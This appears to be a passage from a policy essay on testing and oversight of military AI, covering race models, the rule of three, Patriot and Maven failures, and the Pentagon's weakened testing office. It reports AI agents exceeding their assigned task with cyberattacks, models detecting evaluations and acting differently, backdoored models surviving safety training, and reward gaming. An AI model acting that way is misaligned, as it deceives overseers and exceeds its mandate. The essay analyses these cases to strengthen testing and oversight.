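Hegseth wants the pace-setting projects to iterate rapidly, so that "failure accelerates learning and improvement". That is sensible for many projects, because when a drone flies into a tree, its owner loses a few hundred dollars and the engineers learn something.

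The Patriot air-defence system is a harder case. In operational tests in 2002, the newest version did not meet all its key requirements, but the Army took it to war in Iraq a year later anyway. It did well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the tests, but Patriot batteries also shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three allied airmen. The Army then changed the software, and it has put each major new release through operational tests. Someone who favours speed can fairly point to the missiles that Patriot stopped. The faults also turned out to be the kind that engineers can work on, but the deaths could not be undone, and the airmen had no say in the decision to field the system.

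An update can correct a fault only after somebody notices it. A crashed drone is easy to notice, but a strike on a wrongly listed target may look like a success if it destroys the building and no one visits the site. Software faults also spread quickly. When the Army fields a new missile, the first battery may find a defect before the tenth receives its launchers. If GenAI.mil switched everyone to a new model overnight, any defect in it would reach up to 2 million weekly users at once, by Stanley's September figure.

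Hegseth's strategy does not separate recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones, and it helps to define the difference in advance. For a logistics planning system, a recoverable failure might be any error that staff can reverse within a day, and the military could then deploy the system early and log its mistakes. A system whose errors kill people, or could set off retaliation before anyone can explain them, would not qualify for early deployment.

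### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) made a small mathematical model of how rivalry affects safety. They designed it with a race to build the first transformative AI in mind, but thought it could apply to any technology in which being first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

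When the maximum μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Both have chosen a safety level of s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

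- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

Neither team wants to move when gain and loss are equal, that is, when se/μ = 1/2. This gives

s = μ/(2e)

if μ is less than 2e, and complete safety otherwise. With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. With n teams the 2 becomes n, so five such teams would bring the risk to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams would bring it to zero.

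More knowledge changes the choice. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety x/(1 + e), so weak teams gamble. If both know both capabilities, what matters is the gap between them. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must be less safe than the leader by more than the gap. The leader can discourage this by keeping its own safety down to the gap divided by e, so a close race produces a reckless leader. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

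| μ | Enmity e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case, while a team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, has a reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that danger rises the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. The last row is an exception to that claim, and they point out such cases themselves. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know about their rivals as well as themselves than only about themselves.

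The conclusion depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that precautions only slow a team down, but real testing also finds faults that would have stopped a weapon from working, as it did with the Javelin. The second is that the winner takes everything permanently, which poorly describes armies that replace their software every few months. The third is that any failure is a disaster for everyone. That might be true of an AI that escapes human control or a false nuclear warning, but not of a recommender that misses a truck.

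The model also deals only with knowledge of capabilities. Teams in the model cannot inspect one another's precautions or make binding promises about them. The result is therefore a reason for care in disclosing how well a targeting system performs. It does not show that publishing test procedures, or the fact that a system passed them, would make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to agree on anything safer.

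*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because each firm needs to see whether the other is keeping to an agreement to go slowly. The earlier result differs because it comes from a model of a single race, in which knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to gamble.

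### The charge of unilateral disarmament

The dispute over speed became public in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of Mythos, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was beginning to help build its successors and because agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival company, had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

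He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were meanwhile raising money to keep building.

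Stanley rejected the calls for a slowdown on 23 September, hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States. He said that any technology carries risks, but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This does not answer Amodei, who had not proposed that America slow down alone. Amodei wanted China to be included eventually, and until then he wanted to keep advanced chips from it so that it could not overtake America. He was also writing about how fast companies make models more capable. A military could take three months to test each new model without disarming or slowing the companies down.

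Stanley's worry has merit if only one side holds back. In the two-team model, if μ and e are both 1, each side starts at a safety level of one half. If one side alone moves to complete safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both sides move to complete safety, each still wins half the time and there is no disaster.

That bargain is good for both sides, but either could gain by cheating. A side that secretly lowered its safety to 0.8 would raise its chance of winning to 68% and come out slightly ahead, even after accounting for the added risk of disaster. Two rivals could therefore both want the bargain and still refuse it because neither could see what the other was doing.

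The numbers also depend on enmity. If enmity is 0.5, both sides would choose complete safety without any agreement. Officials who agree with Andreessen that nothing AI might do is worse than a Chinese victory are in effect setting enmity at 1 or higher, which makes the case for racing almost automatic.

It is hard to judge from the public record whether China would reciprocate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Xi dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony. A commentator's summary is weak evidence of a government's policy. One would also expect China to object whatever it thinks about safety, since the plan came with chip controls meant to keep China behind. Trump wasn't offering restraint either, and Alberto quotes him as saying that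 "whoever wins AI wins".

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, fear of a shared disaster would be the reason, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is high. The same logic gives much less support to an agreement on targeting software, where one side's failures mostly kill its own troops or the other side's civilians.

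Much testing needs no agreement between rivals. The airmen whom Patriot killed were on the American side, and an army that tests its air defences against that mistake benefits whatever its rivals do. Reciprocity matters more for precautions that mainly protect other people, because the army that takes them bears the delay while others get most of the benefit. Amodei (2026), discussing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A country can impose that requirement on its own companies and armed forces without waiting for China.

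## How much testing is enough

A government that requires its armed forces to test AI before using it must still decide when they can stop testing. Tests can only show an upper limit on how often a targeting model fails, and that limit holds only in conditions like those of the test, so they cannot prove the model is safe. The right amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure would do, how often troops will use the model, and how closely the tests resemble the war.

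Suppose an army wants the imaginary vehicle-spotting software described earlier to mark armoured carriers in drone video so that analysts can propose them as targets. Testing would begin before the developers trained the model and continue for as long as troops used it.

### Purpose and limits

Testers need a written statement of what the model should do and the limits of its use. The army might want to use the spotter only to find armoured carriers, in daylight, in one region, and always with an analyst who looks at the same picture. The Department of Defense's (2025) guidance on autonomous systems lists "task-based certifications" among good test practices. An official would clear the spotter for that task only, and anyone who wanted to use it at night would need new evidence.

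The statement also determines how finely the model must distinguish between objects. Shelby Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images for the US government and builds Maven's image-recognition models.

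This step produces no evidence about performance, but without it nobody can say later whether a result was a failure.

### Test data

The testers then need images with correct labels, including many with no carrier in them. Pierson explains that these are hard to get because different organisations hold military images at different levels of secrecy, and developers are often not allowed to see the ones they need. Labels also go out of date as an enemy modifies vehicles and changes camouflage. For targeting, NGA has to check a model across sensors, conditions and time, a check that commercial developers can often skip because their customers tolerate errors.

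Testing AI only on easy images is not enough. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) describes a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a model that both civilians and irregular fighters in the area drive. He wants the US military to build a library of such ambiguous scenes and test against thousands of them. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in the military doing more of it.

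The mix of images matters as much as their difficulty. Suppose the spotter marks 95% of carriers and wrongly marks 2% of other vehicles as carriers. The table compares a test set in which half the vehicles are carriers with a real road where one vehicle in 100 is a carrier.

| Out of 10,000 vehicles | Test set, half carriers | Real road, 1 in 100 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers that the software marks | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
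| Other vehicles that it marks | 100 of 5,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Share of marks that are right | 98% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.5% | 98% |

On the real road, two out of three vehicles the software marks are marked wrongly, yet its overall accuracy goes up because most vehicles are easy to rule out. Software that never marked anything would score 99%, since only one vehicle in 100 should be marked. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know what the test set contained.

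### Laboratory trials

In the laboratory, testers run the model over the images and compare its marks with the labels. They can repeat this overnight at little expense. The results show how often the model misses carriers or raises false alarms, and in which weather or with which camera, but not what analysts will do with the marks or how the model will handle scenes unlike those in their images.

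The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives several reasons why laboratory results generalise poorly. For instance, small changes in the input can change the output, and a model's internal numbers rarely have a meaning a tester can check. The department suggests involving testers from the start of development.

Very little of the evidence from real systems is public. For Maven, the latest figures found by War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the software identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models have certainly changed since, but nobody outside the programme can say whether they now match the analysts.

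An older figure is higher. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first Maven algorithm reached about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in December 2017. That algorithm had to recognise people, vehicles and types of building in video from one kind of drone. Without knowing the mix of objects in either test, nobody can compare the two figures or conclude from them that Maven got worse.

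Officials have since talked mostly about speed. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven, but in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director said the best measure of a year was how quickly the models ran, and that the delay had fallen by 80%. Pierson writes that analysts treat automation as advisory even when models outperform people working alone. Models may do better on some tasks, but the one public comparison for Maven suggests that people outperform it.

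For language models, laboratory trials usually mean benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the Washington think tank CSIS searched a repository of research papers and found that benchmarking studies of language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. This was a simple keyword search, so it may have missed relevant studies, and it could not find secret ones. Still, an officer who wants to know how well a model plans a river crossing will probably not find a public test.

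In one of the exceptions, Scale AI and CSIS used scenarios written by experts to test how several models advise governments in a crisis. Callahan reports that the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. An overall score for good advice could have hidden that difference.

### The rule of three

A short formula gives the value of a clean test result. Count it as a failure if the army proposes to strike something that isn't a carrier, and suppose this happens in a fraction p of cases. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is

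(1 − p)^n

Testers want to know how large p could be before a clean result becomes implausible. By convention they draw the line at a chance of 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The last column of the table applies it to a campaign with 13,000 targets, the number that Stanley gave for Iran.

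| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong targets still possible in 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4,700 trials to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. Software that meets the standard can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it would pass 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would pass about three times in four. A supplier who wants to be confident of passing therefore needs software that is much better than the standard requires.

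### Independence and realism

Video makes it easy to collect impressive numbers. A tester could cut 3,000 frames from 30 clips, but if the software recognises a truck in one frame, it will probably recognise the same truck in the next. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between results in the same clip. With 100 frames per clip and r at 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 59 independent trials, and the upper bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. A tester who took one frame each from 300 clips, filmed in 300 places, would have a tenth of the images and a bound of 1%.

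Rare cases cause a similar problem. If 30 of the 3,000 trials involve an ambulance, the testers can say only that the failure rate for ambulances is probably below 1 in 10. They might reasonably want a stricter limit here than for ordinary lorries, and would then have to film many more ambulances.

The largest gap opens when the war contains scenes that the test set does not. Suppose the 3,000 trials are perfectly independent, but 5% of what the drones see in combat is unlike anything in them, perhaps because snow has fallen. In the worst case the software fails in all those scenes, and the overall failure rate could be as high as

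0.95 × 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%

Ten times as many trials of the old kind would lower this to 5.01%, but a few dozen trials in snow would lower it far more. Maven appears to have had trouble with unfamiliar conditions too. GZERO Media (2026) discussed the project's limits with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on it, and reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

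### Attacks and hidden faults

An enemy will look for the conditions in which the software fails and then create them. Testers therefore need colleagues, often called a red team, who do the same. For the spotter, the team might hang nets on carriers, build decoys from plywood or tamper with a few training images. Callahan wants such teams to try to trick systems into recommending unlawful attacks, and to give operators the results to show them the systems' weak points.

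A red team can show that a weakness exists and how much effort it took to find, but its attacks are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. If the team finds nothing, the army learns only that this team found nothing with the skill and time it had.

Some faults can appear without any enemy interference. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which people trained a robot arm to grasp objects by rating what they saw through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look to the raters as if it were grasping the object. In another experiment, a program learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still went to the right.

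The spotter could go wrong in the same way. If every carrier in the training images stood on a dirt road, the software might have learned to mark any large vehicle on a dirt road, and it would pass any test that used similar images. Testers can catch this if they think to show it carriers on tarmac and buses on dirt.

Large language models are also hard to test because they may behave differently when they detect a test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, misbehaviour became more common. Both models date from 2025, and the rates will differ for newer ones. If a model could distinguish trials from war, even a million trials without a failure would be weak evidence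 of how it would behave in war.

CNAS also reports an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to do harm when given a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. CNAS concedes that many such scenarios are contrived and that models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use.

CNAS's most practical proposal is to test the safeguards as well as the model. Testers assume that the model is working against its operators, give a red team the same access to files and email that the model would have, and check whether the controls stop the team. This works even if the model behaves well only in tests, because the red team plays the model's part. CNAS also warns buyers not to reject a model merely because its written reasoning reveals bad intentions. Developers might then train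 the model to hide those intentions, and testers would lose one of their few ways to detect them.

### Trials with operators

On the real road in the example, the spotter gave 95 right marks and 198 wrong ones. If analysts approve every right mark and catch 90% of the wrong ones, they still propose about 20 wrong targets along with the 95 right ones, so about one proposal in six is wrong. If they catch only half of the wrong marks, more than half of their proposals are wrong. To have only one wrong proposal in 1,000, they could miss no more than about one in 2,000 of the wrong marks.

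No analyst is that careful, so the army would need better software or would have to use it only where carriers are common. Testers who measured the software alone might never notice the problem.

People often check a machine's work less carefully than they would do the work themselves, a tendency called automation bias or over-trust. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch for certain events during a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time. Trained soldiers may do better than these students did in a laboratory.

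Experience with AI also affects how much people trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Over-trust was most common among people who knew a little about AI, while those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. A short introductory course could therefore increase over-trust, so an army should test its training as well as its software.

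Distrust also causes problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which AI flew combat manoeuvres. Test pilots could override the AI and often did so too early because its tactics were unfamiliar.

CSIS recommends uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. For the spotter, testers could give two groups of analysts the same video, let only one group use the software, and plant a known number of false marks. They would then see whether the analysts with the software find more carriers and how many of the false marks they fail to catch.

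Tests have to run at a realistic pace. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes NGA's director on an Army goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions, which War on the Rocks gives as an hourly figure. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the 18th Airborne Corps matched the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An analyst who catches nine out of ten false marks with five minutes to look may catch far fewer in 72 seconds.

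The pace was higher in Iran than before. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. A trial could measure this erosion by running the same task at several speeds, though it could not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of combat.

### What went wrong with Patriot

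The US Army had tested the Patriot missile system with real operators for years before it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The trials had predicted Patriot's success against simple ballistic missiles. Exercises had also exposed its most important weakness, but the Army went to war without fixing it. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by replying to an electronic signal, and this equipment often did not work with Patriot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote in its 2005 report on Patriot that many training exercises had shown this problem.

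The war added heavy air traffic. The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units, which engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Multiplying sorties by units gives about 2.5 million possible encounters. Most aircraft never came near most batteries, so the true number was lower, but the board also put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two shootings in 2.5 million encounters is a rate of less than one in a million. By the rule of three, the Army would have needed more than three million failure-free trials to rule out such a rate, which no test range could provide.

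The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles were broad because the designers had written them to cover many types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so the crew had little information from other units about what was in the sky.

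The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the software, concentrating on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot worked largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

A few well-chosen trials might have revealed all this. The Army could have flown a friendly aircraft towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters, with the aircraft's identification equipment switched off, and watched what the computer and the crew did. That scenario is much easier to think of after the accident, but the exercises had already shown that identification was unreliable, so it took little imagination to ask what a battery would do when identification failed.

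### Release, monitoring and updates

After the spotter passes its trials, the army can still release it in steps. At first it might run while analysts work as before, and testers would compare its marks with the analysts'. Next, one unit might use it with a second analyst checking every proposal. The army would then extend it to other units.

A step like this shows how the software behaves with real video and real users, and limits the harm if it behaves badly. But it also gathers evidence slowly. If one unit makes 20 proposals a day, it needs 150 days to reach 3,000. Ten units would need only 15 days, but all ten would be exposed to any fault at once.

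Monitoring continues after full release, because the war changes. By the rule of three, if the failure rate rose to 1 in 100, someone who checked 300 proposals would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This works only if the checker can find out what the vehicle really was. It also misses carriers that the software never marked, so somebody has to search a sample of the unmarked video too.

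Monitoring needs equipment as well. The National Academies committee wanted aircraft and sensors to record the model's inputs and outputs and send the data back for retraining. Commercial tools for this are mostly designed for a fast, constant connection, which units at the front often lack.

Updates are the hardest part of the programme. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every month, and the test unit can run 100 realistic trials a day. The unit finishes 3,000 trials on the thirtieth day, as the next version arrives. If it can run only 250 trials a month, the upper bound for each version is 1.2%.

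After a year, the unit has run 3,000 trials over twelve versions without a failure. That supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only as an average over the twelve. The newest version could fail 1.2% of the time and the other eleven never, and the combined result would look the same. Testers therefore cannot assume that old results still apply after retraining.

Official approval is even slower. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has formal criteria for accrediting image-recognition models and had approved two, one from Maven. By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts have not agreed on how often to retest a model in service.

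The army can save time by using computers to run each new version on thousands of old images overnight, so that testers can focus the slow trials with operators on what has changed. The old images become less useful with repeated use, though, because developers who see their score each month will adjust the model until it does well on those images. Testers therefore have to keep some images hidden and replace others.

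An army can also skip versions. If it took a new model every three months, it could give each one 750 trials instead of 250, which would lower the upper bound to 0.4%. But the models it used would be three to six months old, and the 30-day rule for new commercial models is meant to prevent that.

Pierson objects to delay for a different reason, which is that approval processes keep models from being updated. If the enemy repaints its carriers, last spring's well-tested model may fail more often than this week's barely tested one. The objection is sound, but testers can check whether it applies by running both models on images of the repainted carriers. If the old model does badly, the army should restrict it or bring the new one in early for that task.

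### When the field is the best test

Some engineers and officers go further and argue that real use is the only worthwhile test. No test range has the enemy's camouflage, the smoke or the variety of a war, and combat supplies more cases in a week than testers could stage in a year. Pierson credits Maven's success partly to engineers and operators who improved the models using live mission data.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has accepted this kind of evidence. In June 2025, the Air Force dropped 14 30,000-pound GBU-57 bombs on underground nuclear sites in Iran. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that all of them guided accurately and worked as intended, and that DOT&E then took the bomb off its oversight list. By themselves, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19% (3/n slightly overestimates this limit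 when there are so few trials). DOT&E presumably also had results from earlier trials.

The result also covered only the version of the bomb that was tested. The Air Force has since been developing a new fuze for it, and Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze* reports that the office still wants adequate testing of the fuze. Similarly, a successful test campaign for an AI model doesn't cover changes the developer makes afterward.

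Field use is a good test if each failure is visible, does little harm, and can be corrected before it happens again. A lost drone usually meets these conditions, but a mistaken strike may meet none of them.

The last condition can fail even when everything else goes well. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software made it miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, according to CNAS. The error grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's 1992 report on the failure shows that field use had already revealed the problem. Israeli users had noticed two weeks earlier that Patriot lost accuracy after running for eight hours, and the Army had written a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

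An army can often get field evidence without taking that risk by starting with a less dangerous task. The spotter could sort video so that analysts watch the most promising clips first. A false mark would waste a few seconds, and the army would record every correction an analyst made. After some months it would have thousands of checked marks from drones flying over real roads, and a much better idea of whether to let the software propose targets.

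## Who can stop a deployment

Testing can show that a system isn't ready, but somebody then has to keep it out of service. That is hard if the person who finds the fault has less power than the person who promised the delivery date. A gate binds only if it meets four tests:

- Officials wrote down the threshold before the trials began. For the vehicle-spotting software, it could be no wrong target in 3,000 independent trials.
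- The tester does not answer to the programme. The manager who has to deliver the software cannot choose the tester, cut the tester's staff or withhold data.
- The tester, or somebody else with no stake in the schedule, can refuse. Until that person agrees, nobody may use the system.
- Waivers are costly and recorded. A named senior official has to sign each one, explain it in writing and answer for what follows.

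A gate that fails one of these tests can lose the benefit of the others. Without a written threshold, a tester's refusal looks arbitrary. If the tester has a threshold but no power to refuse, the manager can ignore the test report. And managers will ask for waivers if getting one takes an afternoon and the trials take three months.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent tester. The Director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, and a President who removes a Director has to tell Congress why. The Director can also veto a test plan under section 4171.

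That veto covers the quality of the test, not its result. Full-rate production has to wait for the Director's report, but the department may still buy a missile that the Director finds ineffective. This can be defended on democratic grounds, since the Secretary and Congress, unlike the tester, answer for the country's defence. The Director's influence then depends on embarrassment, because officials who buy a weapon after a bad report know that Congress has read it.

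The neighbouring section 4172, on live-fire testing, is a good example of a rule that is hard to waive. The Secretary can skip full-scale live-fire trials only by certifying to Congress, normally before full development begins, that the trials would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Secretary must also explain how the department will assess the weapon instead.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office but left its legal powers unchanged. The office had 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), and his memo allowed it 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended all contractor support within seven days. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and the department expected to save more than $300 million a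 year.

GAO audited the effects a year later. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that gives many of the audit's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173, a drop for which GAO found several causes. Based on the Military Times staff figures, the average workload rose from about three programmes per person to about four, not counting the loss of contractors. Some staff received programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months, staff could not access the central store of test data because a contractor ran it. The office also lost the senior executives whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

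GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not trace any particular failure to the cuts. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The office has since regained some staff, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

DOT&E cannot refuse a system it does not oversee, and its coverage is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. GAO heard concerns that the armed services might use the route to avoid operational testing, and it asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes.

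The law made the Director independent but left the Secretary in control of the office's budget. Congress tried to fix this in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The office also had no confirmed leader. Hegseth's 2025 memo put Carroll Quade, a Navy official, in temporary charge, and Quade was still signing as a stand-in when the office published DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. By the end of July, the annual reports had disappeared from the office's public website, which makes public embarrassment less effective as a sanction.

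### A board for removing barriers

The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot waive section 4171. But it appears able to waive the 2024 manual on AI testing, and perhaps the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In principle, it could therefore excuse the spotter from nearly every trial described earlier. The board's task is to remove obstacles, so each waiver counts as a success for the people who grant it.

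Some obstacles to deployment are worth removing. If the Army has already reviewed the safety of a jammer, an identical review by the Navy adds little but delay, and a board that abolished such repeats would free testers for more useful work. An auditor would need the board's written reasons, the tester's opinion and an end date for each waiver to tell useful waivers from harmful ones.

Hegseth applied the same thinking to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. It sensibly bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. But ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also reports that anyone who rejects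 a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force whose job is to speed up counter-drone work. If a reviewer has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

The department's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints, mentions no such explanation for approvals. A binding gate would work the other way round and make the person who skips the evidence sign. A reviewer with doubts about an automatic gun beside an airport now has an incentive to approve it and say nothing. The memo does limit this. It does not authorise compromises to public safety, and interim approvals require tests that point to low or manageable risk. Still, somebody has to decide what is manageable, and that person's paperwork is lighter if the answer is yes. Requiring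 a signature for both answers would remove the bias at the cost of one more form. (Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of counter-drone guidance in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports. The provisions above come from accounts of the September text.)

Some rules are so weak that nobody needs a waiver to ignore them. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI in a memo, and GAO asked officials on ten AI projects how they were applying them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says most had taken at least initial steps. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small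 sample out of more than 300. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The division that helps staff apply them could hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

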